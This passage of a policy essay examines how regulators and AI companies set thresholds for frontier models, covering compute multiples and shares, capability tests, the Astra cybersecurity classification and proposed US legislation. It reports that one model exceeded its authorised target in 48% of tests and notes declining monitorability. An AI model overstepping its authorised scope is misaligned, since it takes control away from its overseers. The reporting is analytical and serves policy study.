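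This example also shows the drawback of relying on the calendar, which is simple and hard to dispute but doesn't speed up when progress does. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, so a six-monthly report would come before a 4x trigger, which would take 7.6 months. If it grows 81-fold a year, it rises ninefold in six months, and a 4x trigger would come first, after 3.8 months. Under the new policy, somebody has to notice the acceleration and decide that a model is significantly more capable.

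It is less clear what has happened to the other two ratios. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses an "alert threshold" to flag models. Version 3.1 adds lower capability levels that prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level, according to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI has replaced its beta framework too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company's approach to severe risks doesn't depend on specific compute thresholds in law, but the company could still use a ratio of its own. A company can also schedule its tests by a ratio without publishing it.

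### A fraction of the largest training run

A regulator can also compare a model with the largest one anyone has trained, rather than with its developer's previous model. For example, Erben and colleagues suggest a threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This approach suits a law like the EU's AI Act, which is aimed at models that match the most advanced ones.

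The main attraction of a relative threshold is a steady workload, which a regulator with a fixed staff could plan for. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 (90% confidence intervals). They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. For a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, their median forecast was only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

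The count stays steady because the threshold rises as the largest runs grow, leaving older levels of compute below it. If the largest run uses 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25. After two years of fivefold annual growth, the largest run uses 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is 2.5 × 10^26. If efficiency triples each year, a developer can by then match the ability of an old 10^25 model with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 225 times below the new threshold.

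If that ability was dangerous, training a larger model doesn't make it less so. It may now be more dangerous, because many more people can afford to produce it, but society may also have adapted, for example by fixing the software flaws that such a model could find. Heim and Koessler point out that rising efficiency is a reason both to lower a threshold, so that it keeps covering the same ability, and to raise it, so that it doesn't burden a growing number of small developers. A threshold set as a fraction of the largest run spares the small developers but doesn't keep covering the same ability.

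Such a threshold also makes each company's duties depend on what its rivals do. If several companies train models with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and another then trains one with 10^28, the threshold rises to 10^27 and the other companies' models fall below it. If a company trains the largest model in secret, the regulator sets the threshold too low and examines more models than it intended, which at least errs on the side of caution.

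The fraction can show which models are near the front of the field. This is useful if the main worry is new abilities, because those will probably appear in those models first. But the fraction can't show when an ability becomes dangerous or how widely it has spread, so a regulator might also want to keep a fixed threshold, and raise it only when tests suggest that the models below the new threshold are safe.

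### A third of the original model

The European Commission's guidelines use a fraction to decide who is responsible for a modified model. As an indicative criterion, the Commission treats a business that further trains an existing model as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the extra training takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the rule applies above 10^25 FLOP. A business that does not know and cannot estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. If the original model is classified as posing systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

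The rule exempts the thousands of businesses that make small adjustments and covers those that have done enough training to produce something substantially new. This is a reasonable way to allocate responsibility, but a much weaker guide to danger, because a modification that uses little compute can still matter a great deal. When Anthropic first defined its dangerous-capability levels, it included models that could reach them with extra work costing less than 1% of the original training. For the model above, 1% of the compute would be 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 33 times less than the Commission's criterion. Someone who used that much to remove a model's safeguards would stay well below the criterion, while a business that used 10^25 FLOP to teach a model Finnish law would meet it.

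### A share of a company's computing

A proposal from California could limit AI research by setting a cap as a fraction of a company's computing power. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on AI safety from a panel of four outside experts. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the recommendations would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and would let the government limit the use of AI to design AI. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says companies would report every quarter how they divide up their computing power, and the state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research if it judged the risk unacceptable.

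The recommendations aren't law, and the plan would let the state set a cap but doesn't specify a percentage. Wiblin notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, didn't mention the cap when he named the parts of the plan he welcomed. A law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 wouldn't take effect until January 2028, which Wiblin considers too late. He thinks AI systems could be doing nearly all the work of developing their successors by summer 2027, and that progress might then become several times faster.

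People who worry about such an acceleration have a reason to track shares of resources rather than the size of training runs. A compute threshold or multiple applies to one model at a time, but AI systems could speed up research through thousands of small experiments, each far below any threshold. By the time a large run began, the better methods would already exist. A quarterly report on resource shares could show the shift earlier.

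Capping the share of chips a company uses for AI-run research, however, doesn't cap the number. A company with 100,000 chips that devotes 60% of them to this research uses 60,000. If it grows to 400,000 chips and the state caps the share at 20%, it can use 80,000, which is a third more than before even though the share has fallen by two-thirds. To slow research down, the state would have to lower the cap as the company's total grew, or limit the number of chips directly. The same number of chips will also yield more progress as the AI systems using them get better at research.

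It is also hard to say what counts as an AI system doing AI research. Suppose an AI agent writes the code for an experiment in a few minutes, then starts a run that occupies 5,000 chips for a week. The share is negligible if only the agent's own computing counts, but it could include most of a company's research if the experiment counts too. Wiblin wants the law to define research so that companies can't escape the cap by renaming the work.

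In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a broader category that avoids the question of who is doing the research. They would count all computing that makes AI systems more capable, including safety work that does so as a by-product. Each company would log the chip-hours each job used, converting different chips to a common unit, and record which agent started it. The company's AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs, and the company might publish the totals every two weeks. In their hypothetical example, a company devotes 66% of its computing to improving capabilities before a slowdown and 20% during it, and uses much of the difference to serve more customers.

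Dean and Larsen admit they can't define the category precisely. They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't make large gains in capability with the computing it reports under other headings. This is a sensible test, but applying it requires knowing what the other projects have achieved. Dean and Larsen propose that companies describe a random sample of those projects, perhaps 30 at a time, which would at least make it riskier to hide a large research programme among them.

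Whatever definition the state adopts, a share can show that a company is handing more of its research over to AI, but not how much this speeds up the research. A company could devote half its chips to AI systems that are poor researchers and gain little, while 10% might be enough to double the pace if the systems are very good. To choose a cap, the state would therefore need to know what the systems can do.

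## The case for measuring what the system does

Supporters of response-based thresholds would measure what AI systems can do and base the rules on the results. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's network benefits from the model's hacking skill, however much compute went into training it. If two models were trained with the same compute but only one can find new flaws in well-protected software, only that one needs the stricter safeguards.

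OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber, introduced in November 2026, by training its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to find software flaws and test how attackers could exploit them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. The extra training increased the total number of operations used to train the model, but the same amount of training on tax law would have increased it equally.

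AI companies have broadly accepted this reasoning. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Under the commitments, a company can base its thresholds on capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which the model is used, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. Raman and colleagues found that the early frameworks from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all concentrated on capabilities, including making weapons, attacking computer networks and acting autonomously.

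### From a named harm to a decision

No test measures danger in general, so a developer has to begin by naming a specific harm. Suppose it worries that a small criminal group could use its model to cut off a city's electricity. The developer then works out how the model could help. The group would have to break into the power company's office network, get from there to the machines that control the plant, learn how the equipment works, and open the circuit breakers. Security specialists call an account like this a threat model.

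The threat model shows which abilities matter most. If the group can buy stolen passwords for the office network, a model that helps with the break-in adds little. But if hardly anyone outside the industry understands the control equipment, help with that equipment could make the attack possible. The developer should therefore test most thoroughly whether the model helps with the steps that would otherwise stop the attackers.

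Next it chooses tasks that stand in for those steps, since it can't attack a real city. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, ran a test of this kind while working with OpenAI. Its chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, says Dragos put a model on a mock power-plant network and gave it almost no information. The model distinguished the plant's control equipment from its ordinary computers. It then found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages protective relays, the devices that disconnect a power line when something goes wrong.

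The developer also has to elicit the model's full ability. It switches off the model's refusals, gives it the tools an attacker would have, and lets it try more than once. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then over n attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 65% figure is the better guide if attackers can retry unnoticed, and the 10% figure is better if one failure would alert the power company.

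Scoring involves a similar choice. Suppose the model has a 90% success rate on three of the four steps, but opens the breakers only 5% of the time. It completes the whole attack in under 4% of attempts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05). But if one member of the group already knows how to open the breakers, the chance rises to about 73%. A developer that scores only complete attacks would miss how much the model helps people who already have some of the skills.

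The developer then sets a cut-off with a safety margin. If it would consider the model dangerous at a 50% success rate in simulated attacks, it might act at 20%.

The last step is to decide whether to impose safeguards, which depends on the burden of proof. The developer can impose them only once tests show that the model has the ability, or impose them unless tests show that it doesn't. If the cut-off is 20% and the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 28%, only the second rule would require safeguards.

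This procedure covers only the harms someone has named, which is why Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a ceiling on compute. Raman and colleagues add that focusing on a few advanced capabilities can distract from harms that AI already causes. For example, large-scale discrimination may come from a model's limitations and how people use it, without any dangerous skill. A developer can add harms to its list, but each one needs its own threat model and tests.

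### What the tests can measure

Some measures show a model's level of ability, and others show how fast ability is growing. Whether a model needs safeguards now depends on its level, because a dangerous ability is just as dangerous if it developed slowly. The growth rate helps people decide how soon to prepare for the next level. The cut-offs in this table are illustrations, except for the last, which is Anthropic's.

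| Measure | Level or rate | Example of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Success on dangerous tasks | Level | Completes 20% of simulated attacks |
| Time horizon | Level; its doubling time is a rate | Eight hours on hacking tasks, or a doubling in under three months |
| Help given to novices | Level, relative to what they can do without the model | Success rises by 15 percentage points |
| Combined index | Level; its yearly rise is a rate | A set number of points |
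| Perplexity | Level; its fall over time is a rate | A set value on an agreed text |
| Speed-up of AI research | Change in a rate | Twice the previous pace, sustained |

Success on dangerous tasks is easy to connect to a threat model, but once an AI model scores 100%, the test can't measure further improvement and the developer needs a harder one.

Time horizons are less limited in this way, because testers can keep adding longer tasks. METR, a research organisation, times skilled people on tasks of very different lengths, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form,

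chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^b),

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the chance is one half. If b is 1 and the horizon is eight hours, the model completes a two-hour task 80% of the time and a 32-hour task 20% of the time. The same model thus has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two, so a threshold in hours means little unless it includes the success rate.

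Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. If those rates continued for a year, capability would grow about 3.3-fold in software development and 5.3-fold in cybersecurity. A regulator that set one threshold for both would probably see models cross it in cybersecurity first.

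Uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people, come closest to the harm itself because they include the kind of novice who might cause it. Researchers randomly choose which novices get the model, so any large difference in results probably comes from the model. Raman and colleagues stress that the result depends on what people could do without the new model.

Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task with only a search engine, and three successive models raise that to 20%, 30% and 40%. Each model adds ten percentage points, so a threshold of 15 points over the previous model would never trigger, even though the third model raises the success rate 30 points above the search engine's. Comparing every model with the search engine avoids this problem. But if criminals can already use the second model, withholding the third prevents only the last ten-point increase.

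Combined indices measure general ability. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index from the results of many benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a sets how sharply scores rise as the gap changes. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. By fitting all the capabilities and difficulties at once, Epoch can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests together. A single benchmark reaching 100% matters less, because harder ones can still separate the models.

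A general index is a poor guide to any one danger, because a model that improved only at biology would hardly move it. It is more useful for tracking the overall pace, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose in *How to pace the US frontier*. Most of them work for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. One of their proposals would require companies to devote perhaps 70% of their computing to serving outside customers and 25% to published safety research. The government would watch an index such as Epoch's and adjust these shares if capabilities rose too quickly. Ideally, the index would include some private benchmarks so that companies couldn't prepare their models for them.

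OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e^loss, so it carries the same information as the loss used in scaling laws. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. In the earlier example, loss fell from 2.00 to 1.866, equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute. Perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.5 over the same range.

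OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it alongside other evaluations to set capability thresholds that all developers would share. It also says the company will publish how its own perplexity changes over time. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

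Perplexity would give the companies a common scale if they measured it on the same text and corrected for differences in how they divide text into tokens. But it is the response-based measure closest to training compute, and like compute it is a poor guide to any particular dangerous ability. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so thresholds would have to rely heavily on the other evaluations.

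### The speed of AI research

A threshold can also depend on how much AI speeds up its own development, as in Anthropic's test for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. To apply this test, Anthropic needs a measure of progress, an estimate of the normal pace, and a way to separate the effect of automation from that of more chips or staff.

Requiring the acceleration to be sustained prevents a single result from triggering the threshold. An index that normally rises 12 points a year would rise three in a typical quarter, or six at double the pace. One unusually good model could account for the three extra points. After a year at double the pace, the gap would be 12 points, which would be much less likely to be luck.

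The amount of work AI does, like its share of a company's chips, doesn't show how fast research is going. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Even if all that code is as useful as the old, research also involves choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

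overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If writing code took half of researchers' time and became eight times faster, research as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. If it took 60%, research would go about 2.1 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code could therefore fall above or below Anthropic's threshold, depending on how much of their time researchers used to spend writing it.

A developer could instead test whether a model has the abilities needed to speed up research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied a model release, includes a set of evaluations for "High" self-improvement capabilities. A company can use such a test before its research has accelerated, whereas Anthropic's threshold relies on the acceleration occurring first. But people are worried about the acceleration itself, and a model that does well on research tasks might still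 make little difference in a laboratory that is short of chips.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic have applied their thresholds

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies if it can independently find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

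OpenAI described its assessment as preliminary but acted on it. It paused work involving Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights (its parameters). It had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. OpenAI treated the ability as present until shown to be absent, which is reasonable when a precaution is easy to reverse. If later tests had cleared Astra, the company would have lost some weeks of work.

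OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical by the time it released the model in September. The evidence included a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, the company's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5% and had not crossed the threshold. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its products.

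Astra also outperformed Sol on flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra's training data ended in April, so published accounts of these flaws are unlikely to explain its better results.

Neither benchmark could settle the question, because the Critical definition concerns unknown flaws and both tests used known ones. Astra's discoveries were stronger evidence. It found and used two previously unknown flaws during testing. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in further expert-led tests, Astra found new flaws in a browser and in the kernel, or core, of an operating system, and built working attacks. The experts may have been outside specialists or OpenAI's own. In the browser, Astra ran code outside the sandbox, the barrier that is supposed to stop a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

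One such success shows that the model has the ability, whatever its average score, but not how often it would succeed or at what cost. How much the experts steered Astra also matters, because the definition requires the model to work largely on its own. OpenAI had no numerical cut-off to answer these questions, and it classified the model by comparing several kinds of evidence with a written description. This makes the threshold harder to evade by lowering one score, but two careful companies could interpret the same evidence differently.

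The classification affected which users could access which capabilities. The widely released version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code, but OpenAI says it refuses more advanced requests, such as building an attack to prove a flaw is real. OpenAI later classified GPT-6 Cyber as Critical too and initially limited it to selected, approved customers. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote target, while its predecessor scored 32.1%. Critical is the framework's highest level, so any further improvement will change the scores but not the classification.

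OpenAI tests what its models tend to do as well as what they can do. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is good news for people worried about models acting on their own, but it does little to reduce the danger from a criminal who gets past the safeguards and gives the model a target. OpenAI was therefore right not to lower Astra's capability rating because of its good behaviour.

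Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Experts can check a model's advice about known weapons against established science. There is no such reference for a weapon nobody has made, so testers have to use related tasks and ask experts to judge the model's ideas. Having two levels lets the company add protections in stages, but CB-2, where the harm could be greatest, is harder to test for.

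### Writing the thresholds into law

Companies set these thresholds for themselves, and most can change them when they like. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that Congress make some of them law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the most advanced models. Amodei opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to slow down enough to proceed safely.

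Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes proposed rules for companies developing models at or near the front of the field. A company would have to assess the risks when it starts to train a new frontier model, when it starts to use one internally, and before general release. Government agencies or authorised third parties would test the models, and independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its internal use or further training.

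The fifth element is a capability threshold in the strict sense. If a model reached a specified level of ability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level, the authorities could stop its training or deployment. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, describes this as tying the pace of development to progress in safeguards. A company could therefore speed up its development by improving its safeguards, which a fixed ceiling on compute wouldn't allow.

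The fourth element is a waiting period. A company whose new model was much more capable would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the authorities could extend the wait. This would give human researchers time to study the model before it helped build its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. During those 14 days, it will still use models for security and safety research if it has found them safe for internal use.

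Lifland and colleagues suggest a longer wait, perhaps nine months after training ends. Fist and colleagues report a doubling time of seven months for software development, which gives a rough idea of how far the model doing the research would lag behind the newest one. If capability grows at that rate, it increases by about 5% in 14 days, 35% in 90 days and 140% in nine months. Unlike a calendar schedule for tests, a fixed wait becomes stricter as progress speeds up, because the newest model gains more over the same period.

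Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short. He sees nothing in the outline that would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). The waiting periods would also need a threshold, since somebody has to decide which models are "greatly more capable". Without an agreed measure, a company could release a series of modest improvements and argue that none qualified.

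thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the outline but questions whether its tests would have any force. The leading laboratories already test their models, he notes, and he doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. A power to block models would help with the first problem. It wouldn't help with the second if the decision to block depended on the company's own report, so the independent testing matters a good deal.

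Anthropic's record gives critics another reason for doubt. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential draft from October would have allowed models to be blocked only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. To apply this risk threshold, a regulator would have to estimate deaths or dollars from test results. Amodei's November outline would let the authorities act on the simpler finding that a model has a dangerous ability and lacks the matching safeguards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, agrees with many of the November proposals but predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong legislation in practice.

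The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a narrower proposal, written by Fist and colleagues. It would specify thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If AI research crossed one, the government would encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest research. The companies could use those resources to make further automation safer or to spread the benefits of existing AI faster.

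They think the evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation, but they are less sure how much this would accelerate capabilities or endanger anyone. They are also unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, since the government might regulate badly. They therefore recommend preparations that would be worthwhile even if the danger never arrived. Most of the information needed to set a threshold is inside the companies, so they ask the companies to share how well AI performs specific research tasks and how much of their research they have automated. They would make disclosure compulsory only for matters such as risk management and serious incidents.

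Two bills in Congress would partly address this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models, including any that had shown "when unprompted" that they could materially accelerate or automate AI research. This criterion is response-based, but it gives no numerical threshold for "materially". Read literally, it would also exclude a model that did the same research at an engineer's request.

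OpenAI wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for passing the first would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. InfoQ reports that monitorability had declined substantially in Astra, judging by the reasoning the model writes out as it works. This kind of threshold requires measuring both capability and monitorability, since developers can proceed with a more capable model only if people can still monitor it.

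OpenAI also wants limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, which it would relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further by permanently prohibiting AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pausing advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Both proposals would cap AI's abilities, which is harder than using those abilities to trigger safeguards, because a regulator trying to prevent a company from building a forbidden system would have to predict its abilities or stop the training partway.

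Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project reject approving models case by case. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model might pose in future, so companies could keep taking risks with official approval. This is a serious objection to a law that permits a model whenever tests find no danger, but a much weaker one to a law that imposes safeguards when a test finds a dangerous ability. Astra's working attacks on a secure browser are good evidence of what it can do, even if a failure to produce them would have proved little.

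## Does training compute still track dangerous capability?

A regulator who sets a training compute threshold assumes that the models above it are mostly more dangerous than the models below. Supporters of such thresholds accept that there will be exceptions, but critics think the exceptions are now so common that the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

Training compute can be a misleading measure of a model's ability for two reasons. First, algorithms become more efficient, so after a few years models can reach a given ability with too little compute to cross a fixed threshold. This affects all models, and a regulator who knew the rate of improvement could correct for it by lowering the threshold every year. Second, among models trained at about the same time, some teams get more ability out of each operation than others. Lowering the threshold doesn't correct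 for this, because wherever it is set, some able models will be below it and some weak ones above.

### Why the same compute buys different abilities

Much of the drift between training compute and capability arises because developers save money by using less compute. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, makes this point in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a spring 2024 article in Hyperdimensional. He compares compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks differently depending on how much capital they hold. Banks generally want to grow, even if growth brings stricter rules. But compute is an expense, and a developer that can get the same results with half the operations will do so whether or not a law sets a compute threshold. The EU's rules for online platforms use a threshold of 45 million users, which is more like a bank's capital because a platform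 wants as many users as it can get.

Many of the savings are small, but they multiply. Ball mentions Sophia, a method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, which could reportedly cut the world's use of compute by as much as 10%. With ten independent savings of that size, a developer would need 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the original compute. In practice the combined saving is smaller, because some methods work only in the setting where researchers first tried them. Chinese companies have an especially strong reason to look for such savings, because American export controls keep them short of chips.

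Critics point to small models that outperform larger ones. Ball cites a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year after GPT-4's release, with about an eighteenth of the parameters. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers, gives several more examples, including Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B. The primer draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, who argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to base regulation on.

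These comparisons exaggerate the effect, because training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, while the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon on about 3.5 trillion. The usual formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Llama had about 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute. A fivefold reduction between models released seven months apart is still impressive, but this pair was chosen for its contrast, so it is a poor guide to the average reduction.

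Some of the difference between models comes from their data. According to Cohere, developers can improve a model by removing duplicates and poor examples from its training text, which adds no operations to the training run. Occasionally a new design brings a much larger change at once. The best-known example is the transformer, introduced in 2017 and now used by nearly all large language models. A yearly rate of improvement averages over such jumps, so it may be badly wrong for any particular year.

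A larger error arises in distillation, where a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher has a trillion parameters and took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating a trillion tokens of training data takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the student on them might take another 3 × 10^24. Even a regulator who counts the compute used to generate the data, as the European Commission does for private training data, arrives at only 5 × 10^24 FLOP for the student. That total leaves out the 2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher, although the student couldn't have learned as much with so little compute without it.

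Developers can also combine existing models. Ball describes an experiment in which Sakana AI, a Japanese company, merged open-source models through an evolutionary search, which tries many combinations and builds on the best. The merged model beat both of the original models on benchmarks, and making it took very little new compute. If each original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, their combined total is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The merged model is then well above the EU's threshold if that training is counted, but far below it if only the merging is. Neither total is a good measure of the merged model's ability, because the original models will have learned many of the same things.

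Training compute also leaves out what a model can gain during use by reasoning longer before answering, trying a problem many times, or working with tools and a memory. In Ansari's example, an ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it can compensate with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. These figures are illustrative, and the effect will vary greatly between tasks. If a weaker model succeeds 3% of the time, a hundred independent attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are much more useful to a hacker, who can often see at once whether an attack has worked, than to someone trying to make a toxin, for whom each attempt may take weeks in a laboratory.

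The user must also repeat this extra computation for every task. A hundred attempts of 50,000 tokens each, on a model with 200 billion parameters, take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than two hours on one A100 chip at top speed. A million such tasks would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as a substantial training run. A training-compute threshold is therefore most likely to underestimate a model's capability when somebody wants to use it for a few very hard tasks.

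Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that treats several of these methods as ways to stay below a threshold. Some developers may use them that way, but companies distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and let models reason for longer because the answers improve. The count of training operations would therefore be just as misleading about capability if nobody tried to avoid a rule.

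Training compute can also overstate ability. Cohere cites research showing that models did worse on some tasks as their training compute grew, and that some models performed just as well after researchers removed many of their parameters. An inefficient training run can therefore put a mediocre model above a compute threshold. This is a small problem if crossing the threshold leads only to tests, because the tests will show that the model is mediocre.

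Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with those in other fields, such as low birth weight in medicine, where it sees a clear and direct link between the measure and the harm. This contrast weakens the case for compute less than it seems to, because plenty of babies below the threshold are healthy, and doctors use the weight to decide which ones to examine more closely, much as Heim and Koessler would use compute. The advantage of birth weight is instead that a given weight means much the same from one year to the next.

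### How quickly a fixed line loses its meaning

Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training today, and that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g every year. After t years,

compute needed = 10^26 / g^t.

If training efficiency grows threefold a year, an ability that initially takes 10^26 FLOP would take 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it would take 4.6 × 10^23. Using Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure of about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, the cost would fall to about $2.6 million in the first case and about $320,000 in the second.

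| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after three years | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 25 months |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 15 months |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 10 months |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 7 months |

Researchers have published estimates at each of these rates. The lowest comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI. They compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts, and found that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly threefold a year.

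In December 2025 Ho and a different group of colleagues arrived at an estimate of about sixfold. They placed models on a single scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, and estimated how much less training compute later models needed to reach the same score. Their range extended from 1x, which would mean no progress, to 50x.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, published an estimate of 16x to 60x in the same month. For each of a series of benchmark scores, Aaron Scher of MIRI measured how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across the scores was 16x, and an average weighted toward the scores he considered most informative was 60x.

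These estimates measure somewhat different things. A model that sets a record for low compute may well have learned from a stronger one, in which case MIRI's figure includes the savings from distillation. The figure shows how little compute a developer needs to match an ability that another developer has already produced, but not how much more the leading developers get from each operation in their largest runs, since they have no stronger model to copy. The 2024 study doesn't show this either, because it measured text prediction and so missed most of what developers gain from later training.

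The highest rate, 60x a year, can't plausibly last for long. After three years at that rate, a single A100 running at half its top speed could match today's 10^26 FLOP training run in about five weeks. But even the more moderate estimates are too uncertain to correct a legal threshold by formula. If a regulator wanted the threshold to keep pace with the ability of a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP, the right figure in three years could be anywhere from 8 × 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP, based on the range from December 2025.

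Ball concludes that regulators have no good way to maintain a compute threshold. If they raise it as the largest runs grow, it covers only a few big companies, while smaller companies soon reach the same abilities with much less compute. If they leave it at 10^26, cheaper chips will in time bring much of the industry above it. He would stop using compute to decide which models to regulate and focus on testing standards instead, although he would accept reporting requirements for the very largest runs.

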